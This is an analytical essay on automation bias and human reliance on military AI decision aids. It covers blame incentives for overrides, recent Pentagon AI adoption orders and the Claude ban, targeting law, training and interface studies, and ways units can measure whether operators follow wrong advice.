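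She may have a career reason to do the opposite. Suppose that if she follows the aid and it is wrong, her superiors mostly blame the software and she receives one point of blame. If she overrides it and the vehicle turns out to be hostile, she receives ten. Correct decisions bring no blame. Her expected blame is then 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points if she follows the aid and 0.3 × 10 = 3 points if she overrides it, so approving the attack is safer for her career even though she thinks it is probably a mistake.

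More generally, overriding brings her less blame than following only if the chance that the aid is wrong is greater than

B(wrong override) / [B(wrong override) + B(wrong follow)]

where each B is the blame for that mistake.

| Rule | Blame for wrongly following | Blame for wrongly overriding | Expected blame if she follows | Expected blame if she overrides | She overrides if the chance of error is above |
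|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever overrides answers for it | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 3 | 91% |
| Equal blame for equal harm | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 50% |
| Overrides are protected | 10 | 1 | 7 | 0.3 | 9% |

Blaming both mistakes equally reverses her choice and sets the threshold at 50%, which is correct if the two mistakes are equally harmful. If one does more harm than the other, blaming each in proportion to its harm sets the correct threshold. Protecting overrides from blame also reverses her choice but goes too far, because she would then be safer overriding a label she thought was 90% likely to be right.

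A fair rule can still fail if superiors find out about one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose they blame both kinds equally but learn of only one in five wrong attacks and every missed threat. The expected blame for following the aid drops from 7 points to 1.4, and following it is again the safer choice. Superiors could avoid some of this problem by judging the soldier on whether she made the checks she had time for and recorded her reasons, whatever the outcome.

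These numbers are invented, but real rules do make refusal more work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed the supply of counter-drone equipment. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. The memo concerns permission to field equipment, not advice from AI, but a similar rule for overrides would make rejecting an aid's advice more work than accepting it, even when the operator was right to reject it.

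Pentagon guidance for software developers takes the opposite approach. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the guidance, which took effect on 8 September 2026, treats AI-generated code as unverified input and holds the development team fully accountable for it, so a developer who accepts bad code cannot blame the tool. It also requires human review and approval before AI changes any function critical to safety or security. Such a rule is harder to apply fairly to an air-defence crew, which may not be able to delay a decision for review as a developer usually can.

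### The GenAI.mil memo

On 9 December 2025, Hegseth sent a memo to the whole department announcing GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial chatbots. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) quotes him as expecting every member to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". He added that AI should be "in your battle rhythm every single day".

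This was an order to use a tool, though Hegseth worded it as an expectation. It required daily use but did not name any decision that depended on the tool or tell anyone to accept the output. The website included a reminder to double-check everything.

The memo applied to unclassified work. Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, writes that it covered service members, civilians and contractors, who could enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Hegseth's examples were writing documents, doing research and formatting content. The memo was therefore not an order to consult AI before an attack. It could still affect operations indirectly, for instance if a staff officer relied on an AI summary of unclassified reports that left out an important one.

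Accounts of the training differ. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, which draws on reporting by DefenseScoop, describes a rollout without training or technical guidance. But the Department of War's official announcement of the same day, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), offered free training to all employees, and Lopez gives the address of an online course. Both accounts could be accurate if the training was available but few people had taken it when the memo told them to start. The announcement also gave users a reason to check the chatbot's answers less, by claiming that grounding them in Google searches would "ensure outputs are reliable".

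Staff first learned of the tool from a pop-up on their screens, and some suspected a cybersecurity test. BGR reports that some users later liked the tool for memos, slides and award recommendations, while others doubted it could do much more, worried about invented answers, or found it hard to balance its output with their own judgement.

Many people did not do as Hegseth expected. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* cites an official who put the number of users at just over 800,000 about a month after the launch, or roughly 27% of the department's three million personnel. BGR later reported 1.1 million, or 37%. Most people had apparently never logged in, so in practice the order was more or less optional for them. These figures also don't measure reliance, because someone who logged in once to see what the pop-up was about counts the same as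 someone who used the chatbot for every report.

The department later added ChatGPT and Grok to the site. Lopez's article on the change, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, suggests that users can now get a second and third opinion. These opinions are not fully independent, because chatbots trained on much of the same material may make the same mistakes.

### The 2026 strategy and memorandum

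Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 extended the push for adoption beyond office work. GovCIO reports that the strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and requires the department to deploy the latest models to military users within 30 days of their public release. One project is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to attacks. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI.

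The strategy also tells the department to measure adoption rates and manage them as "decisive variables". An adoption target can pressure people to use a tool even without a direct order. If a headquarters reports how many of its analysts use an aid but not how often the aid is right, an officer can improve the figures by having analysts use it on unsuitable tasks. Frequent new models also leave analysts less time to learn how far to trust each one. An analyst may find out whether a recommendation was right in only a few cases before the next model arrives.

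President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster but also requires rigorous testing. It tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", which is closer to an order to provide AI than an order to follow it. The department had already signed agreements with eight AI companies in May to put their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. That brings these tools closer to targeting work than GenAI.mil did.

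Under the memorandum, commanders remain "responsible and accountable", but the obligations listed under that heading concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not settle how to divide responsibility for a mistaken attack between the operator who approved a recommendation and the commander who told her to use the software. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a related worry in a letter to Hegseth. He asked how the department would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, and what it would do about any change that limited operators' use of their own judgement.

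A commander's order to use a tool should rest on evidence that the tool works in current conditions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned ten officials, each involved in building a different Pentagon AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and six had identified risks in using it in operations. Because the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, it does not show how common these problems are. Some of the ten were also at an early stage.

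The survey also suggests that the orders to adopt AI have more support behind them than the guidance on using it responsibly. A memo set out the 2021 guidelines, and the review's director, Alissa Czyz, distinguished it from a binding department instruction. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The adoption drive also began with memos, but it has a measure of progress and a board that can waive requirements.

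### The order to stop using Claude

The Pentagon has also ordered its staff to give up a tool that many of them liked, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to do so (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*).

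Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer then ordered its removal from all systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Neither decision depended on how often Claude's answers were wrong. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, who is in charge of research and engineering, as saying that the department's leaders were alarmed that they might be so dependent on one supplier. Such dependence is a sound reason to want an alternative even to an accurate tool.

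Some Pentagon staff resisted replacing Claude. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Air Force Times, quotes a technologist who said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Another official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some had gone back to searching large sets of data by hand in Excel. One contractor said the department's IT staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

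These accounts come from a few mostly anonymous people, including contractors whose work the ban disrupted. They show that some users preferred Claude, but not that it was more accurate than its rivals. The contractor also complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, which is relevant to reliability but is not a test of either model. The career remark supports the idea that fear of punishment affects whether people obey an order about tools, but it doesn't show that such fear leads operators to accept an aid's wrong advice.

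The resistance may not have been disobedience, because the order allowed a transition period. Reuters' sources described delay and grumbling rather than secret use after the deadline. Some of the delay was unavoidable. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining its users takes much longer. One government contractor's chief executive told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Maven's makers also had to rebuild parts of the software that depended on Claude.

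The courts have since given mixed rulings. On 27 August, a federal court in California set aside a parallel designation Hegseth had made under a different statute. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the March determination by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished removing Claude.

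### Human judgment and precautions in attack

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. As the Department of War summarises it, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapons must also have performed well under realistic conditions.

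The June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week that the deadline was about to pass. No news outlet seems to have reported a new version by late October, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for appropriate human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

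The directive requires a design that allows human judgment, but this only partly protects an operator's discretion, because a commander can still order the crew to follow the recommendations of a weapon with a working override. The directive also refers to "commanders and operators", so one could argue that the commander exercised the necessary judgment when he gave the order. That argument is more plausible for a missile-defence battery expecting a mass attack than for a strike on a house, where the commander may know nothing about the particular target.

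It is also unclear how far the directive applies to a targeting decision-support system that is not part of a weapon. The directive requires systems with AI capabilities to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI, but its rules are written for weapon systems. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific tests for it, which is slightly too strong given that requirement. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition should expand to include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

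The law of war applies whether or not the software counts as a weapon. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

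An order to follow an aid cannot cancel an operator's duty to stop an attack if she can see that the target is a school. But what she can feasibly check depends on her time and information, and her commander often controls both. If he gives her one minute for each target and no second source, she may only be able to glance at the screen. Because he also planned the attack, he has to consider whether a slower pace would have allowed better checks.

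Often no one is criminally liable for a mistaken strike. Commanders can be liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, so the commander may have no crime to answer for. The armed forces can still discipline the people involved, and the state remains responsible for violations by its forces. Even a superior's order does not excuse an obviously unlawful attack, so an aid's recommendation does not either.

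### Arguments for and against mandates

A commander may have good reason to require one tool. If every company enters its reports into the same system, each can see what the others know, and a soldier who changes units doesn't have to learn a new one. Common use also produces a shared record of errors. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025), by an academic and a US Army general, argues that AI should support mission command, the doctrine under which commanders state their intent and subordinates use their initiative to achieve it. Mission command depends on shared understanding, which common tools could improve. The article is an argument about doctrine and reports no test of this claim.

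A mandate can also overcome algorithm aversion. After watching a model make mistakes, Dietvorst's participants stopped using it even though it predicted better than they did. An order to keep using it would have made their predictions more accurate. A commander can find out whether his unit has the same problem by examining its overrides. Overriding a yes-or-no aid means choosing the opposite answer, so if the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overrides help on balance only if the aid was wrong in more than half of the cases where soldiers overrode it.

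Suppose the unit checks 100 cases in which operators overrode the aid. If the aid was right in 60, the operators turned 60 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected 40 others, a net loss of 20, and a stricter rule would probably help. If the aid was wrong in 70, the overrides produced a net gain of 40 correct answers, and the commander should leave the operators their discretion. The unit would need to find out whether the aid was right in each case, which is easier for vehicle labels than for suspected militants whom nobody attacked or watched afterwards.

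The strongest objection to ordering soldiers to follow a tool is that conditions can change faster than the order can be revised. A commander might sensibly require analysts to follow vehicle-detection software while its alerts are reliable. If the enemy then adopts camouflage that makes the alerts unreliable, the analysts are likely to notice before the commander does, but they would still have to follow the software. If the order only required them to consult it, they could respond at once.

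Requiring one tool everywhere can also lead several units to make the same error at once. If three units watch the same launcher with different tools, and each tool independently misses it 10% of the time, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. If they use the same tool on the same images, all three could miss it one time in ten. Requiring a single tool makes sense only if the benefit of a shared picture outweighs this loss of independent checks.

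Operators may also pretend to comply. An analyst who distrusts a tool can make her decision first, then open the tool and record that she consulted it. Another may copy the tool's answer into a form but work from her own notes. A commander who saw only the logs would think both analysts relied on the tool, and might credit it if their decisions turned out well. Conversely, if someone secretly kept using a banned tool, nobody could check its output or trace its errors. It is unclear from the accounts of GenAI.mil and Claude how common such workarounds are.

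For most decisions about attacks, it seems better to order operators to consult a tool than to order them to follow it, if they have time to check it and can override it without punishment. Air defence against a mass attack is a plausible exception, since a crew may have no time to consider each missile. But a commander who orders crews to follow the aid in such an attack should limit when the order applies, because following it is dangerous when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly.

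### When the order causes the error

The operator in the blame example thought the aid's label had only a 30% chance of being right. If that estimate was fair, she judged the aid correctly and followed it because of the rule, so it would be wrong to call her biased. It would also be wrong to accuse a Pentagon analyst of algorithm aversion for searching a spreadsheet by hand after her superiors banned Claude.

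An exercise could separate the effect of orders from the effect of bias by giving similar analysts the same wrong recommendations under different orders. Suppose analysts who must follow the aid unless they override it approve 30 of 100 wrong recommendations, and those who need only consult it approve 12. The stricter order accounts for the difference of 18. Bias may explain some of the 12, but others may be mistakes that a careful person would also have made. Training analysts to doubt the aid might reduce the 12, but would do little about the 18 if they already doubted it and were afraid to override it.

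An order can also create bias over time. An operator who has to follow an aid has little reason to form her own view, and after several months she may stop forming one. If her commander then withdrew the order, she might keep approving whatever the aid recommended. She would need practice at checking its recommendations as well as permission to disagree with them.

A commander may also have automation bias. If an impressive demonstration leads him to overestimate an aid and he orders everyone to follow it, his misjudgement affects every decision the unit makes with it. An inquiry that examined only the operators could miss his bias, because they may all have doubted the aid's advice and followed it under orders.

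## Training, interfaces and rules that change reliance

An operator who is allowed to override an automated aid still has to recognise when it is wrong. Training, screen design and accountability rules may all help. But a measure that makes people doubt bad advice can also make them reject good advice, and many experiments have counted only how often people followed bad advice.

### Practice with an aid that fails

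Seeing software fail seems to change people's behaviour more than hearing that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system like the one in Manzey's later experiments. The researchers told all of them that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

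In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% also overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. These percentages probably represent eight of ten people and two of eleven, so the effect was large but the sample was tiny. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it). The students who had only heard the warning had presumably learned from the first miss, but an air-defence crew might not survive long enough to do the same.

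Practice with missed alarms did not protect students from wrong advice. At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students practised with false diagnoses. Those students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when it gave no alarm. To reduce errors of both commission and omission, a unit therefore has to rehearse both false alerts and missed ones.

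The same laboratory found that one early failure can reduce commission errors. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), the aid gave half of 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of these students followed it, compared with 20.4% of those who had not seen it fail. The number of correct diagnoses between the two failures, 5 or 20, made no significant difference. Only 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, so the study does not show whether the effect would last through a deployment.

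Students who saw the early failure also trusted the aid less, and their trust did not fully recover during the session. Lower trust could make people reject correct advice, but Reichenbach and colleagues did not report how often students did so. The students who saw the failure checked more of the readings without taking significantly longer.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is compatible with these results if "prevented" means eliminated. Some of the trained students still made errors, but training can apparently make them less common. Even instructions may help a little. In a flight-simulator study cited in *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, people who learned about automation bias and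 were encouraged to verify the system outperformed a control group.

The West Point study is weaker evidence for training than Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* suggests. The researchers compared cadets with civilians but did not test anyone before and after a course. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more cautious. He told Defense One that the result suggests such training could be effective, and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military. The Berlin experiments did test training, but on engineering students using one simulation. A trial with soldiers would need to include both kinds of aid failure and retest the soldiers months later.

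### Deciding before seeing the advice

An operator can record her own judgement before the aid shows its recommendation, so that the advice cannot influence her first look at the evidence. Stein (2026) argues in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a set of conference slides on nuclear safety, that reviewers gradually change how they review when they routinely see AI output first, and that they find this change hard to notice. He does not test a remedy, but other researchers have tested one.

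*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the advice. In another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only on request. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others, so the operators who most need such designs may benefit least from them.

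People may still defer to a machine after recording their own answer. Participants in Holbrook's drone experiments recorded a first answer but usually changed it when the robot disagreed, because they had no way to check which answer was right. An operator needs evidence she can check, such as the original image or a second source, as well as a record of her first answer.

The procedure could also increase algorithm aversion, because a person who has committed to an answer, especially in front of colleagues, may defend it even when the software correctly flags an error. A unit could reduce that pressure by keeping first answers private and treating a well-reasoned change of answer as good work. Time is a harder constraint, since a 30-second pause would have taken half of the minute the Patriot crew had in 2003. Forced pauses therefore suit planned strikes and intelligence reports better than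 air defence.

Reminders take less time, but people can ignore them. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles to add more prominent alerts to its driver-assistance software and to suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In the 2024 study, Kahn and colleagues point out that the update came with no training or certification, only written notes that owners could skip. In April 2024, the American road-safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update. The investigation is a reason to test a warning on users before counting it as a safeguard, though it does not prove the alerts failed.

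### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score should help an operator decide which outputs to check. If the software marks 100 labels as 80% certain, about 80 of them should be right. The operator can then spend her time on the doubtful labels and accept more of the others.

In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested a display that showed how an aid's confidence changed with conditions, using instructor pilots in simulated icing. Pilots who saw the display had fewer stalls than those who knew only the aid's overall reliability, and they were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. This is encouraging because a general warning about the aid might not have led pilots to correct themselves.

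A score can mislead once the unit moves. In the earlier vehicle example, if the display kept showing the 27% from testing, that figure would be too high in a dust storm and far too low on the dangerous road. Operators who followed it would rely on the aid too much in the storm and too little on the road. The unit therefore has to update the base rate and error rates behind the score, or tell operators that the score no longer applies.

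Defense One reports that cadets were more likely than the public to judge the AI by its own confidence indicators. The indicator seems to have been a sentence describing how far developers had tested the AI, which stayed the same regardless of how certain the AI was about a particular aircraft. The cadets' use of it suggests that they would read a confidence score, but it doesn't show that they would use one well if it changed with each aircraft.

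Explanations have a similar purpose. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring complacency, cites research suggesting that people are more likely to become complacent with a highly reliable aid that does not explain its behaviour. But in a 2025 review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust if they are misleading, too technical or too demanding, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. In the Israeli study, more detail closed the gap between software and human officers, but this alone does not show that participants became better at spotting bad recommendations.

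An explanation is most useful when it tells the operator what to check. If the Patriot display had listed the missing IFF reply among its reasons for the "missile" label, the crew might have seen that interrogating the aircraft again could add little and that they needed another source of information. A paragraph on how missiles usually behave would have made the label more convincing without helping the crew test it.

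### Accountability and practice without the aid

People may check an aid more carefully if they know they will have to justify their decisions. *Check the box!* cites another flight-simulator experiment in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on what people have to justify. An analyst who has to explain why she approved so few targets has a reason to approve more. As in the earlier blame example, commanders should hold her responsible for both kinds of mistake in proportion to their harm.

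She also needs the skill to form her own judgement. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* takes the aircraft autopilot as a precedent. Autopilots have improved safety by sparing pilots hours of continuous attention, but the information an automated system provides can also change where users look and how often they cross-check. Kahn and colleagues describe a related concern about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Critics thought automation had left the pilots too little practice at flying in difficult conditions. Investigators also had a more immediate explanation, which was that a flurry of alerts had made it very hard to see what was happening.

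Evidence on skill decay suggests that regular practice without the aid should preserve the skills an operator needs to override it and to work when it fails, but how often soldiers need to practise remains unclear. Practice could also make operators more averse to the aid if it raises their confidence more than their skill, as the overconfident game players in the Army Research Laboratory's experiment suggest. Showing each operator her unaided score next to the aid's score on the same cases would help her decide when to defer to it.

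### How the Army and Navy trained their crews

Patriot and Aegis are the best-known military example of similar software used under different rules. Both can leave identification to a person, identify tracks automatically but leave firing to a person, or fire automatically at threats that meet set conditions unless a person intervenes.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Army's 2002 guidance, which made automatic engagement the default mode for Patriot. Critics said the training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and Patriot's successes in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. Yet in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Requiring human confirmation was not enough to prevent these errors when training had taught crews to agree quickly.

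The Navy tended to rely on its sailors more than on automation. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do the work manually even when the automatic functions are on. A 1991 training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But it also said that if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", even though faulty equipment might explain the missing reply.

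The contrast shows that an armed force can choose how much authority to give its software and that crews can use similar machines very differently, but it doesn't establish which approach is safer. The Army preferred automation because Patriot crews also had to face ballistic missiles, which left very little time for a decision. To compare accident rates fairly, researchers would need to know how many friendly aircraft came within range of each system and how often each crew faced a real attack.

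The Navy's approach also did not prevent serious mistakes on two Aegis cruisers, the Vincennes and the Gettysburg. The 1991 manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it does not show what the Vincennes crew had learned. Doctrine also changes over the decades, so the Gettysburg crew may have trained very differently from the sailors the manual was written for.

The lesson is harder to apply to newer aids. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Patriot and Aegis follow fixed if–then rules, whose results engineers can in principle trace, whereas machine-learning systems behave less predictably outside the conditions of their training. An instructor could teach a Patriot crew exactly which speeds and angles trigger a "missile" label, but may have no such list for an image classifier. Its users therefore need to practise with examples of its failures and retest it when conditions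 change.

A controlled trial would provide stronger evidence than the history does. Researchers could randomly assign crews to the two styles of training, show them the same mixture of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles in a simulator, and compare how many of each the two groups shot down.

### Measuring reliance in a unit

A unit can measure its own calibration with cases whose true answers the exercise staff already know, such as old imagery whose contents later evidence confirmed. The staff deliberately attach wrong advice to some of these cases. For each case, the operator records her answer and her confidence, sees the advice, gives a final answer, and afterwards learns the true one. The staff should plant errors only in exercises or replays, never in a live list of targets.

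A medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is a useful model. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly and inexperienced ones 19.8%. When it was right, both groups rated about 80% correctly. This difference in accuracy combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, so a unit running a similar test should also record what operators would have decided alone.

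Suppose an analyst judges whether each of 100 vehicles is hostile, and the aid is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. Her first answers are right in 60 of the 80 cases and 15 of the 20, so she scores 75 alone. After seeing the advice, she switches to the aid's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where it is right and she was wrong, and in 9 of the 15 where it is wrong and she was right. When they agree, she keeps her answer. Her final score is 78, better than working alone but worse than the aid's 80.

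Her final answer matched the aid's in 86 of the 100 cases, but that figure doesn't measure whether she followed the aid at the right times. The unit should report separately how often she accepted wrong recommendations (14 of 20, or 70%) and how often she rejected right ones (8 of 80, or 10%).

Even these rates need refining, because they include cases in which her first answer already matched the aid's. She had made the same mistake before she saw the advice in five of the 14 cases, and she had agreed with the aid from the start in 60 of the 80. When they disagreed, she gave up a right answer in 9 of 15 cases (60%) and kept a wrong one in 8 of 20 (40%). She therefore switched 60% of the time whether the aid was right or wrong, which means she could not tell its good advice from its bad.

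The table compares her results with two invented outcomes of retraining.

| | Before | After a general warning to doubt the aid | After practice that teaches her when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gave up a right answer for wrong advice** | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| **Kept a wrong answer against right advice** | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| **Final answers correct** | 78 | 77 | 85 |

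After the general warning, she follows a third fewer wrong recommendations but also rejects more right ones, and her total score falls slightly. Measuring only automation bias would therefore make the warning look like a success. The practice reduces both errors and raises her score above the aid's. If a wrong attack is worse than a missed threat, the unit should weight mistakes by their harm instead of counting correct answers.

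One analyst's results are also imprecise. With only 15 opportunities, a 60% error rate is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 80%. The unit would need many more cases, or results from many analysts, to tell whether a course had worked. It also has to vary the cases between tests, or people will remember the answers.

If an exercise plants errors in a fifth of the cases but the real aid is wrong only 2% of the time, analysts may notice that the exercise version is much worse and trust it less than the real one. At a realistic rate, however, 100 cases would contain only two errors. Spreading planted errors over weeks of routine exercises would take longer but be closer to real work.

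This procedure does not measure errors of omission well, because asking the analyst for an answer alerts her that there is something to judge. The staff should test for those errors in a long simulated watch where the aid misses some threats and nobody prompts her to look. They should report the share of the aid's missed threats that she also missed. They should run both tests under the time limits and use directive that she has in operations.

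### The Pentagon's survey of 114 soldiers

In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, including how people interact with them. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the part of this work that an Army weapons laboratory carried out at six events with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry.

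| Event | Soldiers |
|---|---|
| Tabletop wargame | 13 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 |
| Virtual battlefield | 26 |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 |
| Engineering event with platoon exercises | 23 |
| Live fire with an armed drone or a four-legged robot | 24 |

The researchers wrote a new questionnaire because existing ones came mainly from civilians or from young military personnel with little field experience. It asked soldiers to choose between an AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups of questions that soldiers answered in similar ways. They analyzed responses from three of the events, which involved 67 soldiers.

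The analysis sorted the questions into four groups. Three concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but it ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, and suspected that some questions were confusing or combined two questions in one.

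They deserve credit for publishing this, and their access to soldiers is valuable. In the live-fire event, the test ended when all three drones had broken, and only four of the six soldiers with the armed robot could complete a round of practice. Failures like these gave the soldiers a good reason to change their minds about the equipment, which most laboratory studies do not. But most of the equipment was robots and drones rather than decision aids, so even a sound questionnaire would reveal little about whether an analyst follows a bad target recommendation.

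Even a better questionnaire could not replace watching what people do. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who had not seen the aid fail trusted it more as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but the share of the necessary readings they checked did not change significantly. Students who had seen an early failure slowly regained some trust but kept checking almost everything. The West Point cadets and the civilians had similar trust scores but followed wrong advice at very different rates.

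Questionnaires are still worth using alongside measures of behaviour. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people who trusted automation more monitored it less effectively, so the answers can help identify who may need closer attention. They can also help explain why someone relies on a tool. If an analyst approves bad recommendations from a tool she says she distrusts, her commander should look at her orders and workload before sending her on a course about automation bias.

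CaTE's researchers also recorded behaviour, using body cameras, microphones and a virtual battlefield that measured how much soldiers relied on the equipment. They were still analysing these data when they published the 2025 paper. The results should be more informative than the questionnaire, particularly if the researchers know when the equipment was wrong and can count each kind of error separately.

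### The staff to carry it out

"Warfighter trust" is one of the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. The department planned to build it through education, testing, real-time monitoring and user feedback. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) examines how well the department has organised this work. The department's 2022 plan set out 64 tasks. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that 29 of them were incomplete in April 2026.

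The department reported 378 uses of AI in February, but officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the seven vacant posts in its responsible-AI division during a restructuring. The council through which parts of the department share lessons did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts said that during the gap they had problems that more collaboration could have helped solve. When the council resumed, it still had no charter to define its purpose or how often it should meet.

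GAO recommended that the department define the council's role and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports. Four of the ten project officials surveyed said their projects' requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets.

The auditors examined administration and did not test whether anyone followed bad advice. A small central office might matter little if each service trained its own operators well. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that the staff shortage could make it harder to teach service members about AI's limits. The shortage could also slow the collection of test cases and the checking needed to establish their true answers, which a single battalion would struggle to do for every new model it receives.
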